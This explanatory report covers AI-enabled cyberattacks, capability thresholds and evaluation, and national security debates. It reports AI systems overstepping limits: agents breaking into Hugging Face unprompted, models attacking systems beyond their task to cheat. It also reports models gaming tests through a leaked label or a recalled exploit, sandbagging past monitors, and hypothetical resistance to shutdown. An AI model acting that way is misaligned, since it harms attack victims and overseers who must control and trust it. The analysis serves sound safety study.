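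Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group said there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. The scheduled jobs are consistent with his statement, because each automated one part of an operation that people had designed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with no person directing them, so agents probably already have the ability to hack autonomously. Attackers have their own reasons to stay involved, and Anthropic found that they still largely chose the victims and decided how to make money from what they stole.

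### The attack on Britain's benefits department

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) detected an incident on the night of 26 November 2026 and took many of its online services offline as a precaution. Two days later it confirmed a deliberate attempt to gain unauthorised access (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.’s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). Regular pension and benefit payments continued. By 2 December the department had restored the online platform for Universal Credit, a benefit that millions of people receive. It had found no evidence of customer data loss (DWP, *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*).

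DWP was still investigating the nature of the attack at that point and had not said who was responsible, how they had tried to get in or whether they had used AI. News reports mentioned the attack alongside recent official warnings about AI-powered attacks on essential services, but those warnings are not evidence that this attack used AI. Unless investigators find such evidence, the attack shouldn't be counted as AI-enabled.

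### How attacks on large organisations begin

The annual review of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives a broader picture of attacks between September 2025 and August 2026. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways:

- exploiting an application that anyone on the internet can reach
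- phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks someone into handing over a password or running malware
- misusing a valid account, for example with a stolen password
- exploiting a remote service, such as one that lets staff log in from elsewhere.

The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in that year. It gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 of those as nationally significant.

The AI cases fit the same pattern. The February 2026 attacker used valid passwords, the Russian group relied heavily on phishing, and Vapor Panda exploited web applications and reused old keys. The 88% comes from classifying attacks by point of entry, regardless of whether a person or an agent carried them out, so it is neither the share of attacks that happened without AI nor a measure of how much AI contributed.

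Anthropic found that none of the cyber operations it described depended on an entirely new technique. Prompt updates and multi-factor authentication block many of the routes used in these operations, whether the intruder is an agent or a person. However, a French-speaking activist used Claude to exploit an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, and got into at least four sites. A Chinese-speaking group's agents reported more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in one month. Software makers can't issue an update for a flaw they don't know about, though defenders may still notice what the intruder does afterwards.

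The review mostly predates the spread of ARTEX, which Google first saw in its incident investigations in late August. Next year's figures will be better evidence of whether agents change how attackers get in.

### Scale, speed and skill

NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks but unlikely to change attackers' goals. Of these predictions, the documented cases best support the increase in scale.

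In an example of a GTG-1002 break-in, a person spent at most ten minutes on a sequence that took Claude at least an hour. If the work would have taken the person as long as it took Claude, supervising Claude allowed at least six times as many attempts. The real gain could be much larger, or smaller if the person had to check many false findings. CrowdStrike thinks ARTEX probably lets one operator attack more targets, with more techniques, than they could by hand (quoted in *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, The National Law Review, 2026).

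Computing costs probably won't do much to limit this. ARTEX's planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion. At the price AISI paid for a DeepSeek model in its tests, that would cost about $17. Vapor Panda may have used a different version of the model or paid a different price, but even a hundred times that amount would be little for an espionage agency.

The figures for speed are harder to interpret. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. But an agent that tries many dead ends issues more commands than an expert who picks the right route immediately, so the time taken to reach a goal is a better measure. In several cases, according to iTnews, Microsoft saw another Chinese-linked group, Storm-0940, use ARTEX to go from initial targeting to privileged access to cloud systems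 in under three hours.

But fast intrusions don't prove that an agent was involved, because ordinary automation was already very fast. CrowdStrike found that criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to spread from the first machine they controlled to others, and only 27 seconds in the fastest case. Microsoft's three hours covers a longer part of an attack, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

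There is less evidence that agents replace skill, but the attacker of February 2026 is one example. The French-speaking activist, who targeted 42 organisations alone and got inside at least 14, may be another. Anthropic argues that campaigns like this would have required many skilled operators a year earlier, though nobody knows what this person could have done without Claude.

Guru and colleagues gave each banned account a risk score that included the user's technical skill, and found that skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The score reflects how worrying the use of Claude was and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed, so the weak correlation doesn't show that beginners now achieve as much as experts. Many of the attackers in the detailed cases weren't beginners. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group were studying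 at a university's school of computing, and one member was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

Analysts disagree about how skilled Vapor Panda is. Nambiar attributed its campaign to unsophisticated "skids", slang for people who rely on other people's hacking tools. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, Meyers calls the group sophisticated and says that AI let it target hundreds of organisations at once. If Meyers is right, AI mainly helped the group attack more targets, and the number of such groups may stay small. If Nambiar is right, ARTEX supplied much of the skill, and many more people could do the same. CrowdStrike has tracked the group since 2021, which makes Meyers' description more persuasive. But copies of ARTEX still circulate after its developer withdrew it, so less skilled attackers can try it too.

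### Who reports these cases

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI models or protection against hackers. GAO worked from industry reporting, so its two cases are not independent confirmation. After the Vapor Panda campaign, CrowdStrike recommended the type of protective software it sells, and Anthropic concluded from GTG-1002 that defenders should experiment with more AI. Both companies benefit if customers think attacks are serious and the right product can stop them. Anthropic also has some reason to play such cases down, because it had to admit that attackers had got past its safeguards.

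The choice of cases makes misuse look more advanced than it usually is. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel activity. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. They report that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

Other gaps make the problem look smaller. As the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out, Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and more sophisticated attackers may deliberately use others. Vapor Panda, for example, used DeepSeek. Careless attackers are also easier to catch, and CloudSEK would probably have missed the Tajik theft if the hackers had secured their server. A victim's records may show only which commands ran, not whether a person or an agent chose them, so some attacks by agents are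 probably mistaken for attacks by people.

The evidence on ARTEX is the most reliable, because CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Google each found it in their own investigations. It may also help estimate uplift. CrowdStrike has years of records on Vapor Panda, which had not been seen using AI tools before October. The 200 organisations the group attacked with ARTEX in 11 days could be roughly compared with the number it attacked in a typical 11-day period before then, though other things about the group may also have changed.

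## How do evaluators decide that a model has crossed a danger threshold?

A developer has to judge a new model before the public can use it, so it can't wait for records of attacks. The largest AI companies set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the higher of its two levels, for cyberattacks. OpenAI released the model two days later, with limits on who could use it for advanced security work.

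### From a feared harm to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company makes such a decision. For cyberattacks, the procedure has six steps.

1. OpenAI names a harm. The framework covers only "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One fear is that automation will remove the bottlenecks that now limit the number of attacks. Another is that a single person could hack military or industrial systems.
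2. OpenAI states the ability that would make the harm possible, such as carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended network.
3. It chooses tests. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have the ability. Experts can follow up with slower and more realistic trials.
4. Testers try to draw out the model's best performance. They use a version that almost never refuses, the most powerful settings and the best available harness, because a determined attacker would look for the same things.
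5. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.
6. OpenAI attaches safeguards. A model at the lower level, High, needs them before release. A Critical model also needs them during development.

Evaluators don't decide on test scores alone, partly because nobody knows exactly where to set the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a biology test in which the model predicts how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. OpenAI says the threshold was difficult to set. It chose 9.40, where lower scores are better, based on a simple statistical baseline, internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 13.13, so it did not cross the threshold, but another panel of experts might have chosen a different number.

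The testing company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, and in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* it warns against reading the results as a direct assessment of the released model. Test results can also be too low. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound because somebody may build a better harness after the release.

### What the definitions measure

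Other developers use similar thresholds. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2, and Google DeepMind has a set of "critical capability levels". Public rules also define the dangers that developers must assess. The main rules are California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of both.

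The table summarises the definitions. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

| Source | Threshold or risk | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, cyber | Automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI | Critical, cyber | Developing zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
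| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use known types of weapon |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | Significantly helping to create novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level, cyber | Giving enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident, for example through expert-level help with a weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack |
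| EU code | Systemic risk, cyber | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems |

None of these definitions depends on whether a company calls its product an agent. A chatbot could reach CB-1 just by giving a beginner very good advice. Reaching OpenAI's Critical level for cyber does take tools, because a model can't carry out an attack without them, and the framework describes that level in terms of a "tool-augmented model". Autonomy therefore counts where it makes a particular harm possible. OpenAI lists the general ability to act for a long time without human direction only as a subject for further research.

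Expected harm, the term in DeepMind's definition, is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model adds a 1% yearly chance of an attack that costs $100 billion, it adds $1 billion a year in expected harm, the same as if it caused a $1 billion attack every year.

The definitions also set very different minimums for harm. A single cyberattack that did $2 billion in damage would be a catastrophe under California law, but OpenAI's minimum for severe harm is at least a hundred times higher.

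Hallucination has no comparable threshold. OpenAI tracks a risk under its framework only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The risk of invented court citations is plausible and measurable, but no single citation harms thousands of people, and courts can usually correct them. OpenAI does test for hallucinations, but the Astra system card covers them in a separate chapter from the danger thresholds.

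The framework is built to catch single disasters, so it can miss many small harms that add up to a large one. OpenAI excluded persuasion on similar grounds. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves persuasion to the company's usage rules and misuse investigations. The EU code is broader and includes harmful manipulation among its systemic risks.

Hallucination hinders misuse as well as legitimate use, so a developer that makes its model more accurate may bring it closer to a danger threshold.

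### How OpenAI's cyber rating rose

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of data. GPT-5 scored 27% on such exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. In December, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it would plan as though every new model could reach the High level of cybersecurity capability.

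GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without proof that the model had reached that level. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol High rather than Critical, even though Irregular found that Sol could exploit serious, previously unknown flaws in several real systems. The Critical level requires success against many hardened systems, and Sol solved only 19 of Irregular's 197 challenges on real software and hardware.

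OpenAI said on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet tighter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training.

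OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reported a positive finding rather than "cannot rule out". OpenAI had benchmark scores and results from trials against a widely used, well-defended browser and operating system. Astra received the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the model away from dead ends.

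In the browser trial, Astra took 29 hours to find several previously unknown flaws and combine them into an exploit that escaped the sandbox. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

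These results are impressive, but two targets may not count as "many", and OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge how well defended they were. In Irregular's broader tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, and its successes involved previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular reported that most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

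OpenAI's plain-language summary of its finding is also somewhat weaker than the definition. The definition requires exploits of all severity levels "without human intervention", while the summary refers to exploits developed "without a person guiding each step". Astra probably fits the summary. Whether it meets the full definition depends on how one reads "many" and "hardened", and OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

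It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its rules on safeguards. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In the framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. The company was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra using almost the same definitions as those in the 2025 version.

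OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, after new security requirements were in place. Outsiders can't easily tell whether these measures met the standard the framework called for.

In the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cybersecurity. In tests on recent flaws in Chrome and its script engine, GPT-6.2 Astra gained full control in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae. GPT-6.2 Sol managed 50.5%, so within eleven weeks a much cheaper model had an ability previously found in OpenAI's most expensive one.

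The rating could not reflect this increase, because OpenAI has no level above Critical. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that it may need one. OpenAI did change its safeguards, making the new models refuse more high-risk requests by default, partly because early versions had been easier to persuade to break their rules. It acknowledged that this left the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

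### One model under two names

Anthropic separates ability from access more visibly. It released one model both as Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards, and as Claude Mythos 5, which has some of them lifted for approved users. The underlying model has the same abilities in both, so either both have crossed a danger threshold or neither has. The risk from releasing them differs, because a criminal who uses Fable 5 first has to get past its safeguards.

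OpenAI makes a similar division through access programmes and special versions for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports how often its models comply with advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the version for approved specialists, complied with 95.0%. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes the successor to GPT-5.6-Cyber, GPT-6 Cyber, as a version of Astra with further training in finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical too.

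The gap between 1.5% and 95.0% shows how much protection can depend on who has access, but it applies to people who ask openly. On requests designed to trick models, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working on Astra, someone who tried ten would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. The real chance should be lower because OpenAI also has filters and monitoring that can block an answer or ban an account.

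Restricting who can use a model does little to prevent the model from taking unsanctioned actions. An agent can attack the wrong computer even when a careful security company is using Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Cyber for honest reasons. OpenAI's framework therefore treats malicious users and misaligned models as separate risks and calls for safeguards against each.

### What ten test runs can show

Long tests are expensive, so evaluators often run them only about ten times. Suppose a model completes an attack in 3 of 10 runs. Its true success rate, the share it would complete over a very large number of runs, could be quite different from 30%. A common way to find the plausible range is to keep every true rate *p* for which

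|0.3 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/10).

The square root is the typical size of the random error in ten runs, and random errors stay within 1.96 times that size about 95% of the time. The values of *p* that meet this condition range from about 11% to 60%, or from 7% to 65% with a more cautious method. With either method, the same result could come from a model that usually fails or from one that succeeds more often than not.

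If the model never succeeds, the calculation is simpler. A model with true success rate *p* fails ten independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

So ten failures are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. More runs narrow the range, but slowly.

| Runs, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
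| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For anything above about 20 runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

Low success rates matter because an attacker can make more attempts than an evaluator. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten runs of a test. An attacker who runs it a hundred times has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

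Irregular's larger sample allows a clearer comparison. By the same method, Astra's 86 successes in 226 challenges give a range of 32% to 45%, and Sol's 34 give 11% to 20%. These ranges are far enough apart that the difference is very unlikely to be due to luck. But only seven of the challenges are in Irregular's "Elite" category. Neither model solved any of them, and seven failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 35% on such challenges.

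These ranges account only for chance, and they are reliable only if the test is a fair sample of what the evaluator wants to know about. Ten runs on one simulated network can't show how a model would do on other networks.

### Ruling out an ability is harder than proving it

One working exploit, checked by an expert, proves that a model can produce it. A failed test is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may just have been unlucky, had too little time or worked in a poor harness. Explanations like these remained possible when GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the UK institute's hardest range. As models improve, evaluators will therefore more often be unable to prove or rule out a dangerous ability.

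OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High and restricted work on Astra before it had reached a firm conclusion. But a precautionary rating doesn't tell outsiders what the model can do, and it hinders defenders, whose legitimate requests can look like an attacker's. Still, a developer can loosen safeguards that prove unnecessary, but it can't undo an attack. The case for precaution is therefore strong as long as the developer makes clear which ratings rest on proof, as OpenAI did when it changed its wording on Astra after 25 days.

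### Tests that stop working

By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its capture-the-flag exercises and a second test it had used to assess the High level, because both were saturated, meaning that models scored close to the maximum. In SRE-Bench, one of the replacements, a model must work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges with four attempts at each, so the test was nearly saturated the first time it appeared in an OpenAI system card.

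A saturated test can still show that a model has passed an old threshold, but it can't show whether the model has passed the next one. A new test can, but its scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. The developer also chooses the new tests for its own model. In cybersecurity, OpenAI has so far chosen harder ones, adding tests on recent flaws and on real, defended software.

Some scores are too high because the model has seen the answer. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw from 2024 and used that to gain control. It received full marks. The result still shows skill, but a different skill from the one being tested.

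Test designers can also give answers away by accident. OpenAI used to give models five candidate proteins and ask which would bind to a target, without revealing that exactly one was correct. Some early versions of Astra worked this out from a label in the test's software that contained "single_true". OpenAI noticed because it read the models' transcripts, and the leak was one reason it retired the test.

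Other scores may be too low because a model recognises the test and holds back. OpenAI found that when testers told GPT-6.2 Astra to underperform, it could do so without its monitors detecting it. The model also showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. Under the framework, evaluators must either find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability, which is hard to estimate if the model hides its best work.

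OpenAI's own biology tests found that GPT-6.2 Astra had improved little since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognized that OpenAI was testing it and tried less hard, but he offers no direct evidence. The groups also used different tests, which could explain the disagreement even if the model didn't hold back.

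The cyber rating is less exposed to this problem because a model can't fake an exploit that works when an expert runs it. A model can still fail on purpose. When models recognize tests, this mostly undermines claims that a model is below a threshold or will behave well after release.

Another objection is that tests without human defenders, such as those on the UK institute's cyber ranges, exaggerate the danger. OpenAI's definition of Critical mentions hardened targets but not security staff, so a model could be rated Critical and still be caught early in most real attacks. This seems acceptable for a threshold that serves as a warning, because many organisations have no one on duty at night. But it means a Critical rating is not an estimate of how much damage a model will do.

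### Developers as their own judges

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, chose most of the tests, ran many of them and made the decision. Such a company has a reason to rate its models too low, since a high rating brings delays and annoys customers. It may also benefit from a high rating, because it shows governments and security companies how powerful the model is. In Astra's case, OpenAI accepted delays and gave the model the highest rating, so there is little sign that it understated the cyber danger.

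The second decision in the procedure, whether the safeguards are good enough, leaves more to the developer's judgement. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's framework gives examples of suitable safeguards but no definitive checklist. An outsider can check whether a model produced an exploit much more easily than whether a developer has sufficiently minimised a risk.

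OpenAI's tests of whether Astra stays within its task show why outside testing matters. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible exploit tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. But in the simulation that AISI reported in September, Astra attacked targets outside its task far more often than Sol did.

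Both results may be correct, because the simulations differed. OpenAI based its simulation on the Hugging Face attack, and it had trained Astra with a particular focus on respecting security restrictions. On 9 September it amended the system card to clarify how the test related to that training and to add that a lack of failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. At launch, OpenAI's figure alone gave far too favourable a picture.

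AISI can build tests that developers haven't seen, but developers set its schedule. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest range from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI published the system card on 17 November, and AISI published its own results on 1 December. OpenAI may have received the findings before the release, but the public didn't learn of them until two weeks after the release.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that GPT-6 Astra had gone through a voluntary White House review and that officials had asked for no changes to its safety measures, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. This is weak evidence that the safeguards are adequate, because there is no published account of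 what the officials tested. OpenAI made the final decision, not the British or American testers.

SB 53 and the EU code put some pressure on developers to publish their procedures and follow them, but leave much of the detail to the companies, including where to set the thresholds. This lets people who understand the newest models revise the thresholds quickly, but it also lets them do so when the thresholds become inconvenient.

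A danger rating, even an honest and accurate one, binds only the company that makes it. AISI expects that models with downloadable weights may reach cyber abilities comparable to Astra's in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Anyone could then run one without an access programme or a monitor. OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. If the competitor had no safeguards, even weak ones would meet that last condition.

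## Where do national security analysts agree and disagree?

A danger rating describes what a model can do in tests, but government analysts also have to judge who will use such models, against whom and with what success. On 3 November 2026, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI had not invented new ways to attack. On 1 December, the same agency announced a "major step change" in AI's offensive ability. Both statements can be true, because a model can become far better at techniques that attackers have used for decades. Experts who accept both still disagree about how much has changed.

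### From a test result to a likelihood

A test on a cyber range keeps the network, defences and instructions fixed and counts how often a model succeeds. An intelligence assessment has to estimate what real attackers will do, so it also covers factors that no range includes, such as a hostile state's aims. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources.

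A simplified example shows how the two fit together. Suppose analysts see a 50% chance that a criminal group will want to attack a certain hospital this year, a 40% chance that it will then have a capable model, and a 20% chance that it will then get past the hospital's defences. The chance of a successful attack is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4%.

If a better model doubles the chance that an attack gets through, the chance of a successful attack on the hospital rises from 4% to 8%. Even a model that always got through would raise it only to 20%, because the group must still want to attack and get hold of the model. But across 100 hospitals in the same position, the expected number of successful attacks rises from four to eight, so a test result that matters little to one hospital can matter a great deal to a national health service.

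NCSC's analysts express likelihood in fixed terms. Each term stands for a range on the probability yardstick that British government intelligence analysts share.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

An event described as a "realistic possibility" is slightly less likely than not to happen, and "highly likely" events should fail to happen one or two times in ten. Readers can therefore learn little about the analysts from one wrong forecast, but they could learn more from a run of them.

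The terms easily get lost in retelling. According to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, NCSC judged in November that a ransomware attack using AI-powered malware was highly likely to hit Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. (Ransomware locks a victim's files or systems until the victim pays.) The industry association techUK wrote in its summary, *NCSC Annual Review*, that this "will likely" happen, which is a weaker judgement on the yardstick. The agency's own press release, *Cyber chief*, left the probability out of its headline and presented the attacks as fact.

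### How NCSC's judgements changed

NCSC has published three assessments of AI and cyberattacks. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* came out in January 2024 and looked about two years ahead. The assessment to 2027 followed in May 2025. In November 2026, alongside its annual review, NCSC published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks to 2028. The last column of the table gives the judgements in that review and in a speech that Richard Horne, NCSC's chief executive, gave the same day.

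| | January 2024 | May 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on attacks | Almost certainly more of them, with greater impact | Almost certainly more frequent and intense | Highly likely to gain speed, scale and efficiency |
| Source of the threat | Better use of existing techniques | Highly likely to be existing techniques rather than new ones | Old weaknesses, which attackers can now find and exploit at scale |
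| Best-placed attackers | Highly capable states | Highly capable states, with wider access for others highly likely | China, which highly likely has the intent to target infrastructure |
| Most serious prospect | Advanced uses, unlikely before 2025 | Critical systems becoming more vulnerable by 2027, a realistic possibility | AI-powered ransomware attack on infrastructure by 2028, highly likely |

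The entries in the last row describe different events, so the change from "realistic possibility" to "highly likely" doesn't mean one risk has doubled. The 2025 judgement also assumed that defences would lag or stay as they were. A fairly ordinary attack could fulfil the 2026 forecast, for example if a gang used a model to rewrite its malware and then ran the attack by hand.

In all three assessments, NCSC expected AI to improve known techniques. Lindy Cameron, then its chief executive, called the use of AI in attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary" in NCSC's January 2024 press release. The attacks recorded since then mostly support this view, as Anthropic found none that depended on an entirely new technique.

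Some of NCSC's more detailed forecasts have proved less accurate. In 2024, it rated how much AI would help each type of attacker at each stage of an attack. It expected AI to help novices most with phishing and similar trickery, and not at all with moving between machines inside a network, where even the most capable states would gain only minimally. But in September 2025, within the two years the assessment covered, GTG-1002 used Claude for much of the work of moving between machines.

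In 2025, the NCSC considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved. The deliberate attacks recorded so far fit that forecast. The main exception, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, had no hostile group behind it. The NCSC's "unlikely" still means a 25–35% chance, and it warned in the same assessment that technical surprise was likely.

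### The case for a break

Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on the day AISI reported that two models had solved "Zero Energy". The best models had gone from following a planted route in April to finding their own by the end of the year. Haigh concluded that this changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

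According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh told organisations to find and deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to take old systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them. A company that installs updates once a month would need automatic updates, staff on call at night and probably some new equipment to meet that standard. Haigh acknowledged that the measures themselves aren't new, but said they have a new urgency.

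Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, distinguish systems that mainly assist a human operator from systems that plan and carry out a campaign from start to finish in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. They define the second kind as a system able to conduct operations that now take tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. Their example is the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which Chinese intelligence spent months inside government networks and took the security clearance files of millions of people.

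Analysts who see agents as a break from assistants argue that even strong states are limited by a scarcity of skilled operators. IAPS cites an analysis by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, who found that Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became noticeably cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion. On this view, an agent that runs a whole campaign removes that limit, unlike an assistant, because an attacker could send copies against every bank or energy company in a country at once. As costs fall, a middling criminal gang might get abilities that only elite government hackers have today.

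The IAPS researchers also worry about the dangers of having no person in charge. An operation might spread further than the people who launched it intended, or look like an attack on another country's nuclear command systems, before anyone could explain. They consider these outcomes improbable but very serious. A system built to defeat other people's defences might also be good at resisting its own operators' attempts to switch it off.

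No known system meets their definition. GTG-1002 still depended on people, and a run on "Zero Energy" replaces far less work than a large team does in months. The researchers say only that such systems could be feasible before the end of the decade, and they admit that the extrapolation behind this estimate has limits.

The distinction between AI that assists an operator and AI that runs a campaign may also matter less than these analysts suggest. Approving a break-in can take a person only minutes, so attackers can get much of the increase in scale while a person still makes the main decisions. A government that waited for full autonomy before acting would therefore be late. The risk of losing human control over an operation, however, does depend on people no longer being involved.

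### The case for continuity

Several security specialists accept that the risks are real but reject predictions of catastrophe. Johnson (2026) reports the views of four of them in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne objects to the reasoning that AI will be able to hack everything, can therefore control everything and will therefore kill everyone. Each step needs its own evidence. For example, access to a power company's office computers doesn't give an intruder control of its turbines, and an intruder who gains that control may not keep it for long.

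Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, claims that people couldn't unplug an advanced model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, who used to work for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replies that the largest models run only on extremely expensive specialised machines, which exist almost entirely in data centres. The arithmetic supports him, since a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, while a good graphics card in a home computer has perhaps 16 to 32. The model would have to be split across dozens of home computers, and the internet connections between them would make it extremely slow.

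This is a strong answer to Coxon, but it applies only to the largest models running on ordinary computers. A model could still use rented or stolen capacity in a data centre, and smaller models need much less hardware. An agent also doesn't have to copy itself to do damage elsewhere. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on computing power that OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could shut them down, but only after it had noticed them.

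Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), argues that companies already know how to reduce the danger from AI agents. They can monitor what agents do, restrict their permissions and look for abnormal behaviour. He concedes that these controls, like most security measures, reduce speed and capability somewhat.

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, capable of taking over the entire internet. Johnson reports that Ciaran Martin, the founding head of NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei didn't explain how the agents would break in, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape the police. The later "Zero Energy" result is relevant to the break-ins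 but not to the other two points. Taking over one company's network is also very different from keeping control of millions of computers of many kinds while their owners, internet providers and governments try to take them back.

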